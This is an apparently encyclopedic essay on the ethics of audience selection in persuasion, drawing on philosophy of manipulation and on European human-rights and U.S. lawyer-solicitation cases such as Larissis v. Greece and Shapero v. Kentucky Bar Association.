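# The Ethics of Choosing Whom to Persuade

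## What it means to choose an audience

Audience selection is deciding who will receive a persuasive message. Candidates, advertisers, lawyers, preachers and charities all do it, often before they write a word. A speaker can have good or bad reasons for choosing an audience, even when the argument is honest. Moral philosophers who study persuasion have mostly looked at the message itself, asking whether it is true, puts pressure on anyone or plays on fear. They have commonly treated honest argument as the safe case, in contrast to lies and threats.

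Suppose Nora runs a fund that replaces lead water pipes in an old town. She writes a one-page letter explaining that lead leaches from the old pipes into the drinking water and harms small children, that the fund can replace a street's pipes for a modest sum, and that the work therefore deserves money and support. Every statement is true, and the conclusion follows well enough. Nora has four stamps, so she can mail the letter to only four people.

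Nora sends one copy to Amina, who lives with a baby on an affected street and knows nothing about the pipes. She sends another to Tom, who has given to three clean-water charities and will almost certainly agree. The third goes to Ellen, the town's director of works, who alone decides whether the town will match the fund's money. The last goes to Walter, whose wife died a month ago. Nora has heard that he now says yes to any request.

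All four people read the same words, but the ground of selection, meaning Nora's reason for picking each person, differs. Amina needs the message, Tom is ready to agree, Ellen has influence over the result, and Walter has little resistance to persuasion. Few people will object to the letter to Amina, and most will dislike the one to Walter. The letters to Tom and Ellen are harder to judge. Writing to Tom looks like an efficient use of effort, but a fund that writes only to people like him never has to hear from anyone who thinks the money should go elsewhere. Any sensible petitioner would write to Ellen, but the parents who would rather see the town spend on its school don't know that anyone has made a case to her.

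An outsider often cannot tell from a mailing list why the writer chose each recipient. Walter may also live on an affected street, in which case Nora could have written to him for the same reason she wrote to Amina.

### Selection and its neighbours

Tailoring is changing the message to suit a given listener. Nora would be tailoring if she opened with infant health for Amina and with the repair budget for Ellen. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) distinguish between a politician fitting his message to the audience in front of him and looking for an audience that fits his message. They think the second practice was almost impossible to do precisely before digital technology and is now routine. It is usually called microtargeting, the use of personal data to send messages to small, precisely chosen groups or individuals.

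Someone can select an audience without tailoring the argument to it, as Nora does, or tailor the argument without selecting the audience, as a barrister does when the judge is assigned by rota. A candidate who gives each voter only the arguments that will work does both.

Open advocacy is arguing for a position in a setting where anyone concerned can hear the case and answer it. It can still have a target. Nora could read her letter aloud at a council meeting with Ellen in the chair. Ellen would still be the person she hoped to persuade, but the school parents could reply. Philosophers use "publicity" for the requirement that everyone a message or policy concerns be able to see and challenge it. Nora's private letter to Ellen fails that requirement, even though nothing in it would embarrass her.

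Rational persuasion is changing someone's mind only by giving reasons that the person recognises as reasons. Manipulation is influence that exploits a fault or weakness in the target's thinking, or that disregards whether the target sees good reasons. Philosophers dispute the details, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes at length, but this rough contrast is enough for Walter's case. If he reads the letter, follows its reasoning, and gives because the pipes are dangerous, Nora has persuaded him rationally. If he gives because he cannot face refusing, and Nora counted on this, she has manipulated him, even though the letter contains nothing false.

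### Older theories of the audience

The idea that a speaker must know his listeners is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates imagines a man who claims to be a physician because he knows which drugs warm people, cool them or make them vomit. Phaedrus replies that real doctors would ask whether the man also knew whom to treat, when, and how much to give. Socrates thinks most teachers of rhetoric are like this man. In his view, the true orator classifies the kinds of soul and the kinds of speech, learns which speeches persuade which souls and why, recognises the type of soul in the person before him, and learns when to keep quiet.

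Most of Socrates' advice about persuasion in Plato's *Phaedrus* is about tailoring a speech to its hearers. He discusses choosing the hearers when he criticizes writing. Written words reach both people who understand them and people who have no interest in them, and writing, he says, "knows not to whom to speak or not to speak." A reader who questions a text gets the same words back. Socrates prefers live speech from someone who knows the subject, can choose his hearer and can defend what he has said.

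This is in tension with the modern preference for publicity. Plato considers a public notice a defective kind of speech partly because anyone may read it. He also complains that readers cannot question a text, and supporters of open advocacy can agree with him about that. Being able to hear a case is worth much less to the school parents if they cannot question the person making it.

The comparison with medicine also brings in an unstated basis for selection, since doctors choose patients by need and prescribe for their health. Without that purpose, the same skill would work just as well for finding Walter. Plato sees this difficulty and has Socrates speak for Tisias, who taught orators to aim at what sounds probable and forget about the truth. Socrates answers that the speaker who knows the truth is best at producing likenesses of it, and that a sensible man would take the trouble to learn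 this art only to please the gods. Since the first part of that answer concerns skill, the ethics depends on the second part, which rests entirely on the speaker's purpose.

Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca revived the ancient tradition in a 1958 French treatise, later published in English as *The New Rhetoric*. They hold that argumentation is "in its entirety, relative to the audience to be influenced." According to McMaster University's teaching notes on the book, they define an audience as the people a speaker wishes to influence, who need not be the people in the room. If Nora reads her letter to a full council chamber to influence Ellen, Ellen is her audience.

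Their best-known distinction is between persuasive and convincing argumentation. *Perelman's Universal Audience Between Norms and Facts* (2002) quotes the key passage, in which argumentation is persuasive if it "only claims validity for a particular audience" and convincing if the speaker presumes to win over every rational being. Each speaker imagines this "universal audience" based on what he knows of other people, and if a few real people refuse to agree, he may disqualify them as unreasonable. The McMaster University notes record the worry that this standard of rationality remains relative to whoever imagines the audience.

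Still, asking whether one would give the same argument to any reasonable person is a useful check on tailoring. Suppose that Tom and his friends assume no sum is too large to spend on clean water. Nora could win Tom by relying on that premise, but she could hardly offer the same argument to Ellen, who has a budget to balance. The check catches few problems with selection, however, because Nora's actual letter is fit for every reasonable reader and she has sent it to only four. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca do allow that a speaker may decline to address an audience he could win only by ignoble means, but Nora can win Walter with her ordinary letter.

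Lloyd Bitzer, an American theorist of rhetoric, went further in his 1968 essay *The Rhetorical Situation* (Bitzer, 1992), which defines speech as rhetoric when it serves to change something in the world through the people who hear it. A rhetorical audience therefore "consists only of those persons who are capable of being influenced by discourse" and of bringing about the change, not everyone who hears or reads it. On this definition, there is nothing suspicious about picking Ellen for her influence over the result, since that influence is what makes her an audience. Bitzer was defining rhetoric, not judging what is morally permissible. But anyone who condemns choosing people for their influence would also condemn much ordinary petitioning, pleading and lobbying.

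### Persuasion by reasons alone

None of these writers set out exactly what an honest persuader does. Mitchell and Douglas do. On their account, person A rationally persuades person B to adopt an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, if four things hold:

1. A brings it about that B adopts the attitude.
2. A does so only by giving B reasons for adopting it.
3. B adopts it on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons.
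4. A intends all of this.

Anything that meets all four conditions is rational persuasion. Mitchell and Douglas find it plausible that each condition is also necessary, but their argument does not depend on this. They want a definition so narrow that nobody can dismiss a troubling case by saying it is not rational persuasion.

The second condition rules out hypnosis, threats and bribes. A bribe gives someone a reason, but the briber creates that reason to get his way. Mitchell and Douglas define a reason as a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude, and they accept only reasons that the speaker states explicitly, which excludes falsehoods and half-hidden images. The third condition excludes cases where the speaker gives reasons but something else changes the listener's mind. For example, someone telephones a friend to urge her to replace an old phone because thieves could steal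 her data from it. The friend does not care about privacy, but during the call she notices how bad the sound is and decides to buy a new phone. The fourth condition requires the speaker to intend to influence the listener. A speaker who addresses a crowd counts as intending to influence each person in it, including those he did not know were there.

The four conditions don't include A's reason for choosing B, so Nora can satisfy all of them with Amina, Tom and Ellen, whatever her reasons for choosing them.

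In Walter's case, Nora's ground for choosing him may affect whether the fourth condition holds. If she chose him because he no longer weighs reasons, she does not intend him to be moved by hers, so she does not meet the definition of rational persuasion. But she may want him to accept her argument for the reasons in it, and have chosen him because grief makes him less likely to think of objections. All four conditions can then hold, yet the choice still looks bad, and any explanation of why must come from outside the definition.

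### Five ways influence can go wrong

A wrong-making feature is a property of an act that counts morally against it. Mitchell and Douglas collect five from the literature on manipulation, coercion, paternalism and blame.

The first is interference with autonomy, which means reducing someone's capacity to decide for herself or hindering her use of it. This can happen without her noticing. For example, a shopper who buys something because of a subliminal advertisement may feel perfectly free.

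Another is inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, a false impression of the speaker's motives, or too much weight on a weak reason, and true statements can induce it. In one of Mitchell and Douglas's examples, Daphne has just walked past a shop and seen that it is unexpectedly shut. She wants Charles to think it is open, so she tells him that the shop normally opens at this hour, that today is a weekday, and that the sign in the window lists the present time as within opening hours. Charles concludes that the shop is open. Daphne has given him only evidence, and Mitchell and Douglas count this as rational persuasion that wrongs him.

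They define disrespect as treating a person as less than a moral or rational equal, and quote the philosopher Sarah Buss, who writes that a manipulator treats his victim as "a character in his plot." Respect requires treating others as equally valuable and as able to respond to reasons, but it doesn't require pretending that everyone is equally clever.

The fourth feature is harm to the person influenced, and the last is lack of standing. Someone has standing to persuade a person on a matter when their role or relationship makes it their place to try. Mitchell and Douglas borrow the idea from the ethics of blame, where a habitual liar is badly placed to rebuke a friend for lying. They think persuasion has similar limits. A husband may urge his wife to exercise more, but an acquaintance with the same good reasons should probably leave her alone.

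Each feature makes an act pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect. Mitchell and Douglas say that such an act is impermissible unless a stronger reason defeats it. If Walter's tap has the worst water in town, Nora may be right to write to him while he is grieving. But the objection to approaching him now remains, and if waiting a week would do no damage, she ought to wait.

Mitchell and Douglas assume, without arguing for it, that the five features are genuine. They take no side on which matters most, and allow that interference with autonomy may be a kind of disrespect. They also say that the list is incomplete. All five features describe wrongs to the person who receives the message. Omitting wrongs to people who don't receive it is serious for audience selection, because a speaker who selects an audience also decides whom to leave out.

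Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, describes David, a professor who is on his way to give a lecture on vaccine misinformation when he falls into conversation with Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David is about to present the evidence to a hall of students and academics, but he keeps it from Rebecca because he judges her incapable of weighing it. Galley argues that this is paternalism by omission: David distrusts her capacity to engage with his reasons, avoids persuading her because of that distrust, and takes his own judgment of her competence to be better than hers. The charge would not apply if he had kept quiet because he was late or wanted to drink his coffee in peace. So a speaker's reason for leaving someone out can matter as much as his reason for choosing someone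 else.

However, David seems to lack the standing to advise Rebecca about her child, because he is a stranger in a diner and she has not asked for advice. This conflicts less with Galley's view than it appears to, because Galley claims only a prima facie obligation, one that other considerations can override. David may have a reason to speak, out of respect, and also a reason to hold back, because he lacks standing. If he holds back, it should be because the matter is Rebecca's and not because he has written her off.

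Nora left out the school parents because she would prefer that Ellen not hear from them. She does not doubt their ability to reason, so Galley's argument does not help them.

### The case for selection as efficient speech

Nobody can address everyone. If Nora had bought four thousand stamps, she would still have had to choose four thousand addresses, and even a notice on the town hall reaches only the people who walk past it. A defender of selection can argue that choosing an audience cannot be wrong in itself because it is unavoidable.

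Choosing recipients at random would not be better. Most of the letters would go to people with sound pipes and no money to spare, and Amina would probably not get one. Selecting by need helps the listener. Writing to likely supporters spares everyone else a letter they would throw away, and writing to the official in charge gives the reasons to the person whose job is to weigh them. The recipients get true statements and remain free to ignore them. On this view, selection only makes speech more efficient, and when a case looks bad, the speaker must have done something else wrong, such as lying, leaving out what matters or abusing an office.

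Much of this is right, and "Nora chose whom to write to" is not an accusation. But a choice isn't innocent just because some choice was unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a parallel defence of nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences that steer people towards better choices. The defence is that a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so there is no reason to object if she puts the healthier food there on purpose. The reply describes Jones, who is on a crowded subway car on his way to a job interview and cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. He uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this particular bump.

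The story refutes the bare appeal to inevitability but little else. Jones wrongs his rival by pushing him off a train, and the encyclopedia uses the example to argue against deliberate non-rational influence. Nora, however, sends people reasons. A defender of selection can therefore condemn Jones and still question whether Nora does anything comparable to the people who receive her four envelopes.

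The more vulnerable part of the defence is the claim that a person who receives true reasons remains free to judge them. Marin (2024), replying to Mitchell and Douglas in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, describes someone who looks for dietary advice online and finds two camps, one recommending a high-fat diet and the other a high-carbohydrate one. The camps disagree about which blood marker best indicates health, and both can cite scientific studies. The reader has no medical training and cannot tell whose reasons are stronger, so something trivial, such as which camp reaches her first, may settle what she eats for years. If so, a camp that addresses laypeople and avoids physicians can win converts regardless of how strong its reasons are.

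In the reply, Marin blames online environments that encourage people to overrate their own reasoning in specialised fields, but does not draw that conclusion about selection. Marin advises the dieter to stay agnostic and ask her doctor. A defender of selection will be happy with this, since it leaves the remedy with the listener. The advice is reasonable for a healthy adult who has a doctor to ask and time to wait, but Walter, a month after the funeral, is less able to follow it. Most people, grieving or not, are easy to persuade on some subject they know nothing about, and a persuader who knows which subject can choose them for that reason.

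## Air force officers who preached to their subordinates

In 1938 Greece made "proselytism" a crime. The law covered any attempt to undermine the beliefs of a person of another faith through inducements or fraud, or by exploiting the person's inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naivety. Because the last part of this definition depends on the listener, a sermon that was legal when given to a theologian could be a crime when given to a farm labourer. In 1961 the Greek Court of Cassation held that giving free religious booklets to "illiterate peasants" or schoolchildren was proselytism. By 1978 it had decided that being an illiterate peasant did not by itself make someone naive.

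Two prosecutions under this law reached the European Court of Human Rights, which judges complaints that states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. In the later one, air force officers had preached their faith to both subordinates and civilians, and the Court treated the two audiences differently.

### A call on the cantor's wife

The earlier case began in March 1986, when Minos Kokkinakis and his wife, both Jehovah's Witnesses, called on Georgia Kyriakaki in the Cretan town of Sitia. By her estimate, they stayed for ten or fifteen minutes, talking about the politician Olof Palme, peace and Scripture. Her husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, told the police. The Crete Court of Appeal convicted Mr Kokkinakis, finding that he had analysed Scripture so skilfully that Mrs Kyriakaki, who lacked grounding in doctrine, could not challenge him. She testified that the conversation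 had not influenced her beliefs.

In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that Mr Kokkinakis's conviction violated Article 9 of the Convention, which protects freedom of religion. The Court reasoned that this freedom includes a right to try to convince one's neighbour, because otherwise the freedom to change religion would probably mean nothing in practice. It distinguished bearing witness from improper proselytism. Its examples of the latter, taken from a 1956 report for the World Council of Churches, included offering material advantages to recruits and putting improper pressure on people in distress or need. The Court declined to define the term further. It found that the Greek courts had repeated the words of the statute without showing what Mr Kokkinakis had done wrong.

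The judges disagreed sharply about Mrs Kyriakaki. Judge Valticos, dissenting, called her "the ideal victim" of a specialist in conversion. Judge Pettiti, who voted with the majority, thought it dangerous to let the State assess people's weakness in order to punish whoever had spoken to them. Judge Martens thought the Greek courts had in effect made it a crime for believers to proclaim their faith to anyone who knew less about religion than they did. This is a serious objection, since almost everyone knows less doctrine than a practised preacher. Martens allowed that the answer might be different where the State has a particular duty of care.

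### The airmen and the civilians

An air force is plausibly such a situation. Dimitrios Larissis, Savvas Mandalarides and Ioannis Sarandis, the applicants in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), were officers in the same air force unit. They belonged to the Pentecostal Church, a Protestant denomination that expects every believer to spread the faith.

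Airman Georgios Antoniadis joined their unit two months after entering the air force and worked under Mandalarides in the teletyping service. About seven times, Mandalarides and Larissis read to him from the Bible and encouraged him to accept their beliefs. Whenever he came back from leave, Mandalarides asked whether he had visited the Pentecostal church. Antoniadis testified that he felt obliged to join these discussions because the men were his superiors.

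None of the three officers directly commanded Athanassios Kokkalis, but Larissis raised religion with him about thirty times and Sarandis about fifty. At first they hid that they were not Orthodox. Kokkalis described them as very good officers who were always polite, but their approaches bothered him.

Nikolaos Kafkas, who served under Sarandis, said he had started the conversation himself by asking Sarandis why he was so peaceful. Sarandis said it came from reading the Gospel. Kafkas began to read the Bible, took his questions to Sarandis and Larissis, and found their answers convincing. He said that nobody had pressed him to convert and that he first visited a Pentecostal church after his discharge. His father told the trial court that the officers had exploited their rank and had promised his son leave if he visited their church.

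The civilians were the Baïramis family, some of their neighbours, and a woman named Anastassia Zounara. Mandalarides went to the Baïramis house because a relative, also a Pentecostal, was raging at his wife and saying he saw Satan in her. The man grew calmer when Mandalarides arrived. Mandalarides then preached to the family and to neighbours who had come to see what was happening, and urged them all to convert.

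Mrs Zounara's husband had joined the church, and their marriage had broken down. Over about five months she visited the church and the officers' homes to try to understand him. The officers, mainly Mandalarides and Sarandis, also visited her, urged her to join, and told her that the devil possessed her and her children. She developed psychological problems and eventually broke off all contact.

Greek military courts convicted at least one officer over each of these listeners. After an appeal, the overall sentences ranged from ten to twelve months. The court converted them into fines that the men would pay only if they reoffended within three years.

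### Why rank mattered

The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 9 with regard to Antoniadis and Kokkalis, by eight votes to one, or Kafkas, by seven to two. It found, by seven votes to two, that Greece had violated the officers' rights with regard to the civilians.

The Court reasoned that rank can affect every dealing between members of the armed forces, so a subordinate may struggle to rebuff an officer or withdraw from a discussion the officer has started. A conversation that a civilian could freely engage in or ignore may therefore amount to harassment in the military. The Court added that not every religious discussion between people of unequal rank is harassment. It had no evidence of threats or inducements, but the officers had persisted, and Antoniadis and Kokkalis had felt pressured, "even if this pressure was not consciously applied." The mild penalties also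 counted in Greece's favour.

The civilians were under no comparable constraint, and the Court called this decisive. Nothing indicated that the Baïramis family or their neighbours felt obliged to listen. Mrs Zounara had sought the officers out, and the Court took her break with them as a sign that they had not applied improper pressure. That inference is weak, because someone who breaks away after five months may have been under heavy pressure until then. Antoniadis and Kokkalis also resisted conversion, but the Court did not take their resistance as a sign that the officers had not pressured them improperly.

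The officers did not say quite the same things to everyone, but the differences strengthen the comparison. Officers told Mrs Zounara that she and her children were possessed, which is far harsher than anything the airmen reported. If the content of the preaching had decided the case, she would have had the strongest complaint.

Judges Valticos and Morenilla would have upheld all the convictions, partly because an officer's uniform may impress civilians too. Judge Repik would have upheld none. He thought the law too vague, and pointed out that the Greek courts had never distinguished between preaching to servicemen and preaching to civilians, so the officers could not have known that only the first would count against them. His objection is about whether it was fair to punish the officers, and does not settle whether they treated the airmen badly. The officers themselves argued that the airmen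 were adults, old enough to die for their country, and that allowing evangelism only between equals would severely limit religious freedom.

The Council of Europe's *Larissis and Others v. Greece* reports that after the judgment Greece changed its law so that the men could erase their convictions, and said six years later that it had brought no similar prosecutions. The distinction based on rank has lasted. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) discusses the case alongside *Taganrog LRO and Others v. Russia* (2022), in which young Jehovah's Witnesses facing military service had persuaded other conscripts to choose civilian service. The Court found no improper pressure because the conscripts were peers and could walk away. The Court still protects preachers outside the armed forces. Religion Clause's *European Court of Human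 Rights Rules in Favor of Jehovah's Witnesses* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Court ruled against a Bulgarian town's blanket ban on door-to-door religious propaganda. It held that mere exposure to beliefs one does not share cannot justify a general ban on peaceful missionary work.

### Whose place it is to persuade

Another possible explanation of what the officers did wrong is that they lacked standing, which is one of the five wrong-making features that Mitchell and Douglas list. Their main example is Bertha, who has just learned that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Her acquaintance Alice has a firm opinion and good reasons for it, which Bertha would probably find convincing but has not asked to hear. Mitchell and Douglas think Alice may wrong Bertha by offering them anyway.

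Timing is one problem, because Bertha's decision is important but not urgent, and she should have a chance to think about it before others give their opinions. If she had already decided and made an appointment, Alice would be too late. Their relationship also matters, since a close friend is likely to know what Bertha values and what mistakes she tends to make, while an acquaintance is not. Alice's involvement would be easier to defend if she only made suggestions and acknowledged that the choice was Bertha's. Mitchell and Douglas admit they cannot say exactly where standing begins and ends.

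They also think persuading without standing is often wrong in other ways. Alice makes it harder for Bertha to reach her own view, and pushes her to deliberate before she means to. Alice also implies that Bertha could not have worked the matter out alone, and may talk her into a choice that is bad by Bertha's own values.

By this standard the officers lacked standing, because their authority over an airman's work did not extend to his faith. But Mandalarides had no better standing with the neighbours who had come to see what the commotion was, and neither did Mr Kokkinakis with Mrs Kyriakaki. The standard therefore counts against most missionary work among strangers. A defender of the account can fairly reply that the Court was deciding what a state may punish, and that people have a legal right to do many things that mildly wrong others. So the judgment doesn't show that the officers treated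 Mrs Zounara well. But the reply does not explain why the airmen had a stronger complaint than the Baïramis neighbours.

The point about when to deliberate explains more. Bertha can change the subject or go home, but Antoniadis had to discuss his faith whenever his commander raised it.

Marin accepts Mitchell and Douglas's argument but thinks it leaves out the listener. In Marin's view, it also matters whether the listener is competent to settle the question by her own reasoning, and whether her surroundings allow her to reason well. The Greek courts had asked a similar question about Mrs Kyriakaki's grounding in doctrine, with poor results. Marin, however, advises listeners to recognise their own limits rather than asking a court to find those limits and punish the speaker. The advice to defer to an expert also works less well for religion than for diet. Any cleric Mrs Kyriakaki consulted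 would have had his own church to defend, and the nearest authority was her husband.

Marin's point about surroundings applies better to the airmen. In a barracks, unlike on the online platforms that Marin blames, a man can reason as well as ever and still be unable to decline a conversation. Antoniadis may have judged the officers' arguments well, but he complained that he had to keep listening to them.

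### Choosing subordinates or using rank

The Court did not ask why the officers had picked these airmen. Nothing in the testimony shows that the officers were looking for men who could not refuse. They served alongside the airmen, also preached to civilians, and belonged to a church that expected them to evangelise. An officer who has never thought about his rank can still make a subordinate feel trapped, so the officers wronged Antoniadis even if they had no bad reason for choosing him.

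It also does not follow simply from having subordinates in the audience. Suppose Mandalarides had pinned up a notice about a Bible reading in town, open to all ranks, and had never asked who went. He would still have been seeking converts among his men, but Antoniadis could have ignored the notice.

An officer's reason for choosing to preach to airmen can make the wrong worse, though. Suppose he tries his fellow officers first, finds that they argue or walk off, and turns to the airmen because they can't. An airman might feel no more pressure from him than from an officer who had never thought about whom to choose. But this officer also disrespects the airman by relying on his inability to leave, much as Nora relied on Walter's grief, and the officer's own rank helps create the weakness he exploits.

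Choosing whom to approach also matters for a practical reason. An officer cannot set his rank aside during a conversation, however kindly he speaks, but he can take his message to people who are free to walk away. That is one of the few reliable ways to avoid misusing his rank.

### The airman who asked

Kafkas is the hardest of the three airmen to classify because he said nobody had approached him. The majority accepted the Greek appeal court's finding against the officers because that court had heard Kafkas and could judge his credibility. The majority concluded that he "must have felt to a certain extent constrained."

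Schermers, Rozakis and colleagues (1996) had already objected to this finding in *Larissis and Others v. Greece*, as members of the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the complaint before the Court did. They argued that a convert's own testimony should carry special weight. The appeal court had relied on the father's earlier statements without hearing him in person, although he was largely repeating what he claimed his son had told him, and the son had come to court to contradict him. Judge van Dijk took up the argument in his dissent. He accepted the Court's general reasoning about rank but thought evidence should be able to rebut the assumption of undue influence. He added that if the conversion made the son's testimony suspect, the father's presumable displeasure at the conversion should have raised doubts about the father's testimony too.

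Mitchell and Douglas's account partly supports the dissenters, because it treats advice as better timed once someone has asked for it. Kafkas's question gave Sarandis standing to answer, but it did not guarantee that Kafkas could end the discussions. An airman who asks his commander one question may not know how to refuse a tenth conversation months later. However, Kafkas said that he kept coming back with questions of his own, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trapped.

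Kafkas's testimony for the officers is more credible because he gave it in October 1992, about three years after his discharge, when Sarandis could no longer give him orders. Successful pressure could have produced a convert who sincerely believes that he chose freely, but a court that discounted testimony for this reason could never believe any convert. Van Dijk had the better argument. If Kafkas's account is true, the officers did not wrong him by answering his questions. An officer in Sarandis's position can avoid wronging an airman by answering what he is asked and leaving the airman to raise the subject again. Mandalarides instead raised it himself, questioning Antoniadis after every leave.

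## A lawyer's letter to people about to lose their homes

People can put down a letter more easily than Antoniadis could walk away from his superiors. In 1985 a Kentucky lawyer named Shapero wanted to write to people facing foreclosure suits. In his draft he told them that they might be about to lose their homes, that federal law might let them stop the creditor and gain more time to pay, and that they could call his office for free information, adding "Call NOW, don't wait."

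Shapero sent the draft to the state commission that regulated lawyers' advertising. The commission did not find it false or misleading, but refused to approve it because a Kentucky rule barred lawyers from sending advertisements in response to a specific event in the recipient's life. The state's highest court then replaced that rule with one from the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national organisation of lawyers, which had much the same effect. Lawyers looking for paid work could send circulars to people who might in general find their services useful, even to every household in Kentucky, but they could not single out strangers they knew needed those services, such as households facing foreclosure.

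In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Shapero. The Court treated his letter as commercial speech. If such speech is lawful and not misleading, states may restrict it only by means that directly serve a substantial public interest. Kentucky's strongest argument that it had such an interest rested on a case from ten years earlier, in which a lawyer had visited accident victims in person.

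### The lawyer at the bedside

In February 1974 an Ohio lawyer named Ohralik heard at his local post office about a car crash that had injured Carol McClintock, an 18-year-old he knew slightly. He visited her parents and then went to the hospital, where he found her in traction and asked her to sign an agreement. She wanted to speak to her parents first. Two days later he came back with a contract that gave him a third of anything she recovered.

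Her passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert, was also 18 and had just come home from the hospital. Ohralik visited her uninvited, with a hidden tape recorder, and gave her what he called a "little tip", which was that the driver who hit them had no insurance but the McClintocks' policy might pay her up to $12,500. She told him she did not really understand what was going on. He offered to represent her for a third of the money, and she said "O.K." When he telephoned the next day, her mother told him they did not want to sue anyone or to hire him. He insisted that Wanda Lou had made a binding agreement. Both women eventually dismissed him, and he sued them. McClintock paid him $4,166.66 to settle.

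Ohio's highest court suspended Ohralik indefinitely. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the suspension in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), with eight justices in favor and none dissenting. The Court had no finding that he had harmed either woman but held that it did not need one, because the rule was meant to prevent harm before it happened. It relied on the undisputed facts and on the general danger of such visits. In these visits, a trained persuader presses an injured person for an immediate answer, often with nobody else there to offer another view or to testify later about what he said. Justice Powell wrote for the Court that the victim's "very plight" makes him more vulnerable to influence and may make advice more intrusive.

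Yet Ohralik's tip was apparently correct, and Holbert needed it, as Justice Marshall pointed out while agreeing that Ohio could discipline Ohralik. On the same day, the Court protected a lawyer named Primus, who had also picked someone in need, a woman whom a doctor had sterilised, and told her that the American Civil Liberties Union would represent her for free. Choosing people by need is therefore not enough to make an approach either innocent or wrong. Marshall thought Ohralik's offence lay in the circumstances of his visits and his methods.

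### Brennan's argument

Kentucky's bar association called Shapero's letter "*Ohralik* in writing". The state's courts had reasoned that people facing foreclosure may feel overwhelmed and judge badly, so a lawyer who writes to them can easily exert undue influence. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority in *Shapero*, replied that they would be just as overwhelmed if they read the same offer in a newspaper, where Kentucky had to allow it. He asked whether the lawyer's way of reaching them helped him exploit their condition. A letter did so less than a visit because people could put it in a drawer, without a lawyer there to demand an answer.

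On the short mailing list, Brennan observed that the only reason to send such an offer to a broad group is to reach the people in it who need the service. He wrote that a state may not ban speech "merely because it is more efficient."

A defender of Nora's four envelopes has a very strong argument here, and it does not depend on American law. If Shapero had written to the whole state, a woman on the foreclosure list would have received the same offer on the same morning in the same state of mind. Shortening the list seems to change nothing for her, so if the mass mailing would not have wronged her, it is hard to see how the targeted letter could.

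Selecting whom to contact can also help people whom open channels miss. Marshall had argued in *Ohralik* that many people never get a lawyer because they don't know they have a legal problem or can't find anyone competent. The old custom of relying on word of mouth worked for people whose acquaintances knew lawyers. It also suited established firms better than small practices that had to look for clients. The ABA, the Florida Bar and two associations of trial lawyers were among the organisations that urged the U.S. Supreme Court to uphold Kentucky's ban.

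Brennan admitted that a personal letter carries risks. The reader may overestimate how well the lawyer knows her case or how serious her trouble is. A lawyer working from a faulty list may alarm someone who has no legal problem. But a state could deal with these risks without a ban. It could make lawyers file their letters with an agency, prove what they assert, explain how they found the recipient, or label the letter as an advertisement.

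### What a shorter list changes

Justice O'Connor, dissenting with two colleagues, accepted that the majority's result followed from the Court's earlier rulings on lawyers' advertisements, but she thought those rulings were mistaken. She argued that a lawyer's unsolicited advice is a free sample that most people cannot evaluate, and that his wish for business is likely to colour it. She also gave reasons to think that a targeted letter leaves the woman on the foreclosure list worse off than a general one would.

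One reason is that a letter about a homeowner's own foreclosure suggests to her that the writer knows her situation and cares about it. O'Connor thought that people see through this when the writer is selling stock tips, but that a lawyer belongs to a profession that is supposed to put clients first. People who seldom deal with the courts may also find a lawyer's personal letter intimidating and therefore hard to ignore.

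This is a fair objection to the opening of Shapero's letter, in which he wrote that the foreclosure had "come to my attention", but a weaker one to his list. He could have used the same list and opened with a question, as if he were writing to everybody. That would have removed the false intimacy, but the reader would not have known that he had picked her out. He could have avoided both mistakes by saying that he had found her name in court records, and Brennan had suggested that a state could require such a statement.

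O'Connor's other point is harder to answer. Even if an official reviews a targeted letter, other lawyers will rarely see it, so a lawyer who exaggerates in one has less reason to worry about his reputation among them. Any rival or critic can read a newspaper advertisement, but not letters sent to forty frightened households. Filing the letter puts it before one expert, who may be busy, but a neighbour who hired the same lawyer last year and regretted it still won't see it. A mass mailing therefore differs from a short list even if the recipient reads identical words, because the short list leaves out the people who might have warned her.

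That is a reason for openness, though, and it falls well short of justifying Kentucky's ban. Shapero could have posted his letter publicly and still mailed it only to people in foreclosure.

### Thirty days after an accident

Florida tried a narrower restriction, barring lawyers from writing to accident victims or their relatives about injury and death claims until 30 days after the accident. G. Stewart McHenry, a lawyer who routinely wrote to them sooner, challenged the rule together with his referral service, Went For It.

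In *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule five to four. O'Connor, who had dissented in a series of earlier cases on lawyers' advertising, wrote for the majority. *O'Connor's Canons* (Hobbs, 2016) describes the case as her opportunity to start the cure she had called for in *Shapero*.

The Florida Bar had submitted a 106-page summary of a two-year study. Lawyers in the state were mailing 700,000 solicitations a year, 40 per cent of them to accident victims or survivors. In a survey, 54 per cent of the public said that contacting people about accidents violated their privacy. Among people who had received lawyers' mail, 45 per cent thought its purpose was to take advantage of "gullible or unstable people", and 27 per cent thought less of lawyers and the courts because of it. One man complained that a lawyer had written to his mother three days after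 his father's funeral.

O'Connor distinguished this case from *Shapero* on several grounds. Kentucky had banned targeted letters at any time and to anyone, had argued only that lawyers might overreach, and had offered no evidence of harm. Florida's ban was brief, rested on privacy and the profession's reputation, and was supported by data. Brennan had reasoned that if a lawyer invades someone's privacy, he does so when he discovers her troubles, not when he writes to her about them. O'Connor answered that the letter injures people by confronting them with their loss "while wounds are still open", and that throwing it away does not undo the injury.

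She was right about that. The letter hurts the widow, who would hardly mind that the lawyer had read about the accident in a newspaper. A circular to the whole town would not hurt her in the same way, so here the short list does change what happens to the recipient.

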